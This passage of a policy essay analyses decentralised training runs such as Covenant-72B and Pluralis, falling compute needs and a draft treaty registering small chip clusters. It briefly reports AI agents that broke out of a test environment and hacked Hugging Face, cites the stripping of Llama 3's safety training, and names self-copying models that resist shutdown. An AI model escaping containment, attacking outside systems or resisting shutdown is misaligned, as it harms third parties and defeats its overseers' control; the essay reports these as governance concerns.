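The drawback is that machines have to exchange data during every step. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. The activations for one passage of text take up 67 megabytes. Sending them from one layer to the next takes about 5 seconds on a 100 Mbps connection, so getting through all the layers takes nearly 3 minutes. Training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes. Pluralis therefore redesigned the model to restrict activations to a much smaller set of possible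 values, which lets it send about a hundredth as much data. Each transfer in Snewin's example then takes 0.05 seconds.

This problem is less severe for larger models. Doubling a layer's width doubles the data it has to send but quadruples the computing, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

Other groups split the model differently. Some models contain "experts", sections that each handle only some of the tokens. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had each machine train only some of the experts. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way on 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

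### INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect launched the INTELLECT-1 training run in October 2024 and invited anyone to contribute computing power, although according to Lidin and colleagues it accepted only approved participants. The machines were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. At its peak the run had 14 nodes with eight H100 chips each. Each node took 100 training steps on its own between exchanges of data, which the nodes sent as 8-bit numbers. An exchange took 8.3 minutes on average, so the chips were computing about 82% of the time.

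The result was a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens with 6 × 10^22 FLOP. It wasn't very capable, scoring 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Epoch AI rates it about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from the same period that was trained with a similar amount of compute.

In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 over the internet, but only for the later stage, in which a model learns by attempting problems. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes contributed, mostly by generating attempts, which took four times as much computing as the weight updates. The nodes could use a version of the model that was a few updates out of date, so they didn't have to stop while new weights arrived. The run shows that the final stage of training is easy to distribute, but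 others had already done the earlier training, which takes more computing. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

### Pluralis and the volunteers

Pluralis has come closest to having volunteers train a model at home. Its Node0 run in September 2025 used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, some on connections as slow as 80 Mbps. Machines dropped out so often that some could average their corrections with only 10% of the others in their group. The software let them keep training and periodically resynchronized their weights.

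Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that the run produced a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on 36.6 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% of its rated speed could perform in about seven weeks. That is very little computation for 1,700 cards, even though they came and went and were not all working at once.

The next run was longer. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. That is 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half of INTELLECT-1. The public dashboard that Pluralis kept during the run showed that, at one point in May 2026, machines Pluralis operated itself supplied 92% of the network's rated speed of about 28 H100-equivalents. Contributors supplied the equivalent of little more than two H100s, although the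 paper's description suggests that the public supplied most of the computing. The shares may have been different on other days, but I don't think this run shows that volunteers can train a model of this size on their own.

### Covenant-72B

The largest run by compute is Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anybody with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants did, but no more than 20 contributed to any one update, and the average was 16.9.

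Covenant AI paid participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency, so it had to guard against people who tried to get paid without doing the work. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, tested a sample of updates by measuring how much each improved the model's predictions. It also assigned each participant specific text to train on. If an update helped more with random text than with the assigned text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and Gauntlet gave them a negative score.

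Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of at most 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up, which are hard to reconcile with a 70-second exchange. After 146-fold compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is still about 2 gigabytes, which takes nearly two and a half minutes to upload at 110 Mbps. Downloading 20 of them at 500 Mbps takes over ten minutes. Either the connections were several times faster than stated or the exchange took longer than 70 seconds. Even at the stated speeds, the chips would have been computing about 60% of the time, so the method would still have worked.

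Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. These were not home computers, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain services company, describes the participants as anonymous miners on home connections. In 16-bit arithmetic, eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so every node would have been just large enough to need registering under the draft treaty.

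Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%), which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Meta used nearly twice as many tokens, but better training data was available by the time Covenant-72B was trained, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

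### Larger claims since then

Covenant AI's founder took the company out of Bittensor in April 2026, after a dispute over who controlled the network. According to BlockEden.xyz, those who stayed planned to train a 1-trillion-parameter model in May. I found no sign that they did. The project, now named Teutonic, has released a 10-billion-parameter model, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes the weights of a 110-billion-parameter design as random and not yet trained.

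Some announcements give a model's parameter count, which is a poor measure of how much training took place. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls his company's 100-billion-parameter run the largest over the open internet. It used 48 A100 chips (the generation before the H100) across five American data centres, but the company stopped it after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. The run used roughly 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. It is useful as a test of splitting a very large model across single chips, which ran at about 65% of the speed they would have reached side by side. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four nodes, but doesn't say how much text the model processed.

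Project Tapestry may eventually become larger. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April so that institutions in different countries could train a shared model without handing over their data. Its first results, in September, came from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. According to the *Project Tapestry* page, the Alliance plans a small base model for the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale attempt for summer 2027 or later, if the partners can find the chips, data and money.

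As of early December 2026, Covenant-72B therefore appears to hold the record for computing.

| Run | Date | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | Up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Node0 | September 2025 | Over 1,700 consumer cards in total | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | Up to 20 contributing nodes of at least eight B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
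| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 330 contributor nodes, plus Pluralis's own | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 48 A100s | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google is developing the same methods for its own data centres, where the main problem is hardware failure. In DiLoCo, every group of chips has to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without this requirement. Each group, or "learner", trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its model to a central synchroniser, which can proceed with as few as one learner. The synchroniser waits briefly for others if there is time, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that fails can rejoin later with the current model weights.

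With eight learners, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, and the method needed roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of the failures that would occur among 1.2 million chips, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can also keep running with fewer chips. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips, so the million-chip result is only a prediction about reliability.

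The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in one run, and with learners that joined only when spare capacity was available. An operator could therefore train on whatever old chips were available, and a regulator that closed one site would only slow the run down. The synchroniser would still be a weak point because all the learners depend on it, but it runs on ordinary processors and would be easier to move or copy than a cluster of AI chips.

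### What is lost as more machines join

Adding machines speeds up training but makes each operation less useful. To explain this, Rahman describes two copies of a model descending parallel valleys, where lower ground means fewer errors. Each copy is improving, but their average may lie on the hill between the valleys.

Epoch AI draws on experiments that Zachary Charles and colleagues published in 2025. Going from one node to eight had the same effect on quality as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for n nodes is

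1.5^(log₈ n)

which gives about 1.8 for 20 nodes and 6 for 10,000. By this rule, Covenant-72B got the benefit of only about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure for 10,000 nodes is a long way outside the experiments. It may also be too pessimistic for large models, because Charles and colleagues found that the loss shrinks as models grow.

Google's test scores with eight learners were nearly the same as with conventional training. This looks like a better result, but a 1.5-fold difference in computing might change the scores by only a point or two.

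In Project Tapestry, halving the number of times the sites merged their models made the result about a third worse, even though the total amount of training was unchanged. The sites had very different hardware and each trained on its own data, which probably made the copies diverge faster than in DiLoCo's original tests. The 500 local steps between merges that worked for Google's researchers may not work for a group of strangers using whatever machines and data they have.

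A compute threshold does not adjust for these losses. A run spread over 10,000 nodes could use 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the draft treaty's limit, yet produce a model no better than one trained with 10^24 FLOP in a single building.

### Whether such runs could catch up

Epoch AI is optimistic that the internet can carry a much larger run, but treats whether anyone could gather enough chips for it as a separate question. INTELLECT-1 used only local steps and 8-bit numbers. Switching to 4-bit numbers and sending a quarter of them would allow a model 8 times larger over the same connections. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so training this model would take 64 times more computing. Overlapping communication with computing would allow perhaps another factor of 4. The total is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. Nobody has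 tested all these methods together at that scale, but Covenant-72B, a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, has since confirmed part of the estimate.

When Epoch AI published its survey in December 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier runs. The gap is still about that size between Covenant-72B and xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier runs, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of 4 a year. At that rate it would take about five years to close, though Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half.

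Epoch AI doesn't expect growth to continue for that long, and it uses two older projects to estimate how far it could go. Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 100 days, that rate would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. The comparison is generous because the peak came in the first months of the Covid pandemic, when volunteers had an unusually good reason to help, and because protein simulations split into separate jobs that need little communication. With the sixfold loss for 10,000 nodes, the same computing would produce a model equivalent to one trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

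The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network uses about $30 billion of equipment. That much money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's own machines can't train models, because their chips can only calculate hashes. But Bitcoin shows how much private investment a decentralised network can attract when it pays well, although reaching that level took more than a decade.

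At 20-fold growth a year, decentralised runs starting from the size of Covenant-72B would reach the Folding@home ceiling in about 15 months and the Bitcoin ceiling in just under three years. Epoch AI estimates three to six years, seemingly because it uses the rate at which the gap with the frontier closes instead of the rate at which the runs grow. On either estimate, they would run out of hardware before they caught up with the frontier. If the frontier kept growing 5-fold a year, it would exceed 10^30 FLOP in five years, hundreds of times the Bitcoin ceiling.

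Growth already seems to have slowed. Training compute for the largest run rose about 8-fold in the 16 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, which is a little under 5-fold a year and no faster than at the frontier. No larger run has appeared in the nine months since, whereas the earlier trend of 20-fold growth a year would have produced one of about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Two record runs are weak evidence for a trend, and one well-funded project could restore the old pace. But much of the earlier growth probably came from starting with very small experiments.

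The networks may also be smaller than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 1/300 of a leading data centre. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues later published imply only about 7 × 10^16, which would be about 1/4,000.

Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised training won't reach the frontier this decade therefore looks sound, and perhaps even cautious. Regulators have less reason to be reassured, because their limits don't rise as the frontier advances. A run at the Folding@home ceiling would be 20 times larger than the draft treaty allows, and dangerous models may come to need far less computing than that.

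### How visible these runs were

None of these developers tried to hide. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* announced the 72-billion-parameter run while it was in progress and released a partly trained version of the model. Pluralis showed its network's computing power on a live public page. The runs were also far below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk and the 10^26 in California's law, so they show little about how a developer with a reason to evade one of those limits would behave.

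A project that recruits strangers has to be easy to find. Covenant AI's participants registered on a public blockchain and stored their updates in space rented from Cloudflare, a large American internet company, at addresses every participant could see. An inspector could have joined the network, copied the addresses and asked Cloudflare to close the accounts. Pluralis's machines found each other through a shared directory, and a central service controlled which of them could take part.

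An operator who owned all the machines would not need public registration, payments or scoring, and could send its updates over private encrypted links. The published runs show that the training methods work, but not whether a large secret run would stay hidden, because nobody has tried to hide one and then publicly reported the result.

Network traffic might reveal some nodes. In Covenant-72B, each participant had to download about 40 gigabytes every 21 minutes, or 2.7 terabytes a day. That would be very unusual for a house but ordinary for a commercial data centre, which is where someone with eight B200s would probably keep them. Exchanging data less often would reduce the traffic further, but would make the model somewhat worse.

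Secrecy also limits the supply of hardware. The Folding@home and Bitcoin ceilings apply to projects that anyone can join, while a secret operator can use only the chips it can buy, rent or steal. This limit matters little at the scale reached so far. The published batch sizes imply that Covenant-72B needed about 80 days of continuous running on 17 servers, which would cost around $1.6 million at $50 an hour per server. Rahman's simulation, which assumes a single well-funded operator with many small sites, is therefore a better guide to evasion than the volunteer projects.

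Home computers matter much less for now. In the Node0 run, more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards together did about as much training as one H100 could do in seven weeks. A regulator that searched homes for them would intrude on many people and find very little computing power. It would do better to look for the servers.

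## Capable models trained below the legal thresholds

A regulator searching for servers has to know how many it takes to train a dangerous model, and that number keeps falling. By the end of 2026, some of the world's most capable models had taken less computing to train than the threshold in California's law.

### The Claude models of 2026

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing these models used. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion under backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than 10^26 FLOP.

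SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't qualify, however capable it is. Anthropic is probably still subject to the law, because training a single model above the threshold makes a company a "frontier developer". But developers have to publish a safety report with a release only if the model is a frontier model. A rival that matched one of the smaller Claude models, and had never trained anything larger, would have no duties under SB 53.

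The law counts the later stages of training, so its counting method does not explain why capable models fall below the thresholds. Anthropic's figure also includes those stages, according to a clarification that backslashN reports.

Counting only the compute used in pretraining would miss capability gained in later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* describes Kaplan's data on Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but a lower score, 137 compared with 149.

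SB 53 also has gaps unrelated to compute. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It may not have meant the compute threshold, since SB 53 makes a loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or injury. A lower FLOP limit might therefore have made no difference.

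### Why thresholds go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If a new method reaches the same test scores with a third of the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of these gains combined with falling chip prices. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that everyone, including those already ahead, gets a better model for the same money.

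They illustrate this with an unspecified "Capability X" and three developers with different budgets. The richest developer reaches X first. Later, efficiency improves enough for the middle developer to train a model with X, but by then the richest has a considerably better model. The developer with the smallest budget has to wait even longer to reach X.

A dangerous capability should usually appear first at a large company, which gives regulators some warning before others can reproduce it in a server room. But over time, a fixed compute threshold covers less of what it was meant to cover.

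Estimates differ on how fast the computing needed to reach a given capability is falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under 3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put many capability tests on a single scale and estimated a reduction of about 6-fold a year. Test scores also reflect improvements in the later stages of training, which probably explains some of the difference.

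Progress may have sped up since then. Radar Digital reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the loss, so the estimate doesn't directly measure algorithmic progress. Improvement in the models' measured capabilities did not speed up as much.

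### When sixteen chips would be enough

The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered. At 40% of its rated speed, such a cluster manages about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today is out of reach by a factor of 500. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the wait is

t = log(500) / log(r)

or 5.7 years at 3-fold a year and 3.5 years at 6-fold. The unit is fixed to the H100, so faster chips don't shorten the wait. They only make the cluster cheaper.

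This calculation assumes that a saving found at 10^26 FLOP works equally well at 2 × 10^23, and there is good evidence against that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They ran small models with and without the main innovations and could explain less than a factor of 10. From the published literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain that they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of model, with today's transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the run.

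Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into subnetworks and uses only some of them for each input, might save just 10% of training compute at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. In that case, someone with sixteen chips would benefit less from the method than the company that invented it.

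By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, eleven years of progress produced less than a 100-fold gain for small models, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the wait would be 15 years.

| What has to happen | Gap to close | At 1.5-fold a year | At 3-fold | At 6-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today fits on one 16-H100 cluster | 50-fold | 10 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
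| A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP fits on one cluster | 500-fold | 15 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP fits on twenty linked clusters | 45-fold | 9 years | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |

All the waits assume a run that lasts a year. The last row includes the 1.8-fold loss from spreading a run over 20 nodes.

The slowest rate is probably too slow for this purpose, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used very small models. A run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about two-thirds of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, should benefit from some of the compute savings that appear only at scale.

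The largest open run so far, Covenant-72B, looks more consistent with the slow rate, though. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B with about 57% of the computing, or about a third after correcting for the efficiency lost by distributing the training. That is a 3-fold gain in two years and eight months, again about 1.5-fold a year. This is only one comparison on one test, and Covenant AI was mainly trying to show that its network worked.

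A small developer also has to know the efficient methods, and the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. Plan A, a proposal for an internationally monitored pause, would make such advances public. Its reasoning, as the commenter backslashN summarises it, is that publication would be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use the methods. Anthropic's disclosure makes that assumption doubtful, and another commenter in the thread concludes that the pause could not last as long as hoped.

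Nesov is less alarmed. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then have cut the computing needed by a factor of three, so an equivalent model would still take 10^26 FLOP. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only in models of that class, small clusters are still far from being able to train them. The company doesn't publish figures that would confirm his guesses, but he is right that the important unknown is how much computing the dangerous capabilities take, rather than how much a good model takes.

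### Fine-tuning and distillation

Someone who wants a dangerous model may not have to train one from scratch. Many developers publish their models' weights, and changing an existing model takes very little computing.

In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 models so that they would answer requests they had previously refused. On a single graphics chip, this took one minute for the 8-billion-parameter version and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter version. Even an H100 chip at full speed performs only 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in half an hour. Meta used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train the larger model, over three million times as much.

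Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, and trained Qwen to imitate the reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at the rental price Covenant-72B's participants faced. The model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Part of the gain came from making the finished model think longer before answering.

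Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's output. The weaker model's FLOP count excludes the compute used to train the stronger one, so it can be a poor guide to the weaker model's abilities. This may apply to some of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov suspects that one of them, Opus 4.8, may have been trained partly on output from the larger Mythos 5.

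A thousand examples can't teach a model much that it didn't already partly know, and a distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher outside the subjects the examples cover. Someone also has to train the strong model first, probably a large company. A regulator can therefore still influence whether that company publishes the weights and how closely it watches for customers who are collecting the model's answers to train their own.

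A 26-minute training job on two servers doesn't show up in electricity data or satellite images, and it needs no connection to other sites that a monitor could detect. Even with full access to the cloud company's logs, an inspector would see it among many similar jobs from businesses adapting open models to write insurance letters or sort invoices. The jobs differ in their training examples, so the inspector would have to read customers' data to tell them apart.

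Existing rules mostly don't cover fine-tuning runs this small. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen2.5-32B, that would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The s1 run used at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of that. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set an even higher threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

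### Lowering the threshold

The obvious response to more efficient training is to lower the threshold. To keep covering models of the same capability, the threshold would have to fall tenfold every 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or every 1.3 years if it improves sixfold.

This problem already affects Anthropic's proposed federal limit of 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the company's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he added on 30 November that 10^25 is about 100 times below the level of leading models and would disadvantage smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure came four days later.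 Sacks may be right about the very largest models, but the gap is less than tenfold for most of the Claude models of 2026.

His argument about who would be affected is stronger. At $50 an hour for eight B200s running at 40% of their rated speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million, which few companies can afford. A run of 10^25 costs $19 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Once the regulator had lowered the limit to 2 × 10^23 to keep covering the same capability, a run at the limit would cost about $390,000, and the regulator would be dealing with university departments and checking on everyone else who owned similar hardware.

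California may stop using size as the test for some of its rules. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Legislators had removed independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, according to the California Assembly analysis. Universal standards would remove the incentive to stay just below a threshold. They would also cover every small developer, so their effect would depend heavily on how demanding the baseline is.

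Another option is to regulate models by what they can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, and developers held back in pretraining might push harder there. Anthropic would rather test finished models for their capabilities and ability to evade monitoring, and measure how much of the company's own research is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes.

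These tests would be a better guide to danger than a FLOP count. But they work only for developers who cooperate, since an evaluator can't test a model without knowing that it exists. A regulator would still need a way to find the other developers, and a capability limit doesn't indicate how small a cluster to look for.

### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues against trying to keep capabilities from spreading. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming cheap enough for almost anyone to use. Controls meant to prevent such wide access would have to become more intrusive as costs fell. She proposes using the buffer to make society more resilient, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than such controls.

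Pilz, Heim and Brown reach a similar view from their two effects. They argue that large developers, which tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, should test for them and share what they find, and that governments should prepare defences before the capabilities spread. They also allow for direct intervention to slow the spread of the most dangerous ones. The performance effect helps defenders, because by the time a small group can train a model that finds flaws in software, the software's owners can use a much stronger model to find and fix the flaws.

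The buffer might last anywhere from 3 to 15 years for someone who has to train a model alone on sixteen chips, but it ends the day a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open models were only about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A government that wanted time to prepare would therefore gain more from delaying the release of a few dangerous models than from searching for small clusters. Such a delay also has a drawback, since published weights let many people use and study AI without depending on a handful of companies.

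Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think that how quickly its effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on the models' capabilities. This is encouraging if attackers are also slow to adapt, but less so if the slow organisations are the defenders. A hospital may take months to install an available software update, while a criminal group of five people can change its methods in an afternoon.

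Some harms may have no adequate defence, however long the buffer. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) warns about bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Immune systems in people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. Adamala and colleagues doubted that any countermeasures would be sufficient and recommended that nobody create such bacteria. In a case like this, a few years' notice mainly helps to strengthen the prohibition.

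Monitoring training runs may not be the best way to prevent someone from making mirror bacteria. Making them would take years of work in an advanced laboratory, with unusual materials and skills, and there are far fewer such laboratories than owners of AI chips. AI could reduce the skill required, but someone would still have to do the physical work. The argument for monitoring small training runs is stronger for harms that need no laboratory, such as a model that copies itself from one computer to another and resists shutdown. Better computer security would help against that, but nobody has shown that it would be enough.

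## A draft treaty that registers every cluster above 16 chips

The most detailed plan for controlling training on small clusters is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to halt work on such systems, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to agree to this yet. But their draft sets numerical thresholds for how small a cluster states would have to find, and a MIRI researcher has since run simulations to test whether those thresholds would work.

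An Executive Council, at first just the two leading countries, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under it would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the thresholds as AI methods change.

### What the treaty would ban

The rules depend on how much computing a run uses.

| Size of run | Rule | Runs of that size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed | Node0 |
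| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and approval from inspectors on site | INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1-405B |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned | |

In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over all its training code, give supervised access to all its data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present in person, would have to approve the run in writing. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the results looked worrying. At the rental price that Covenant-72B's participants faced, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $19,000. A start-up in Texas with a slightly larger job would need a Chinese official's signature, unless it worked in an exempted field such as medicine or self-driving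 cars. The treaty would treat unauthorised training that breaks these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

The separate limit on further training exists because many large models have published weights that nobody can take back. Small modifications would stay legal. The s1 fine-tuning run, for example, used about 1/400 of the computing that would trigger reporting.

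Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the size of leading models in 2025. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model takes. A low limit also leaves some margin for better algorithms that reduce the computing needed.

### The 16-chip line

States can't observe FLOP directly, so the treaty relies on controlling hardware. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", which means a set of AI chips with a combined speed of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The chips must also be in the same place, have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or be networked to work on a task together. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in one building.

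The 25 Gbit/s rule is meant to separate data centres from homes and offices. Links between AI servers are faster than that, and nearly all home and office internet connections are slower, so two neighbours' computers don't count as a cluster just because both are online. The condition about working together covers distributed training over slow connections, so the draft already makes such training illegal if the nodes add up to more than 16 H100s, but someone still has to discover that the nodes are connected.

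Each state would have 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment on site. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lab with slightly more chips than that would still own them but could no longer keep them in its building. A cluster would have to be switched off if inspectors couldn't tell whether it was training a forbidden model.

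The 16-chip limit is a compromise between several considerations. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming they run at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be even harder to enforce. The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, concludes that nobody can fully rule out that a state is actively hiding a facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

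Satellites and electricity data are almost useless for finding a 16-chip cluster. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to rely mainly on compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand in their chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. The treaty's text allows 120 days for everything, but an appendix gives a more realistic timetable: clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, the rest within two years, and "Never" for a single H100.

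### Who would be watched

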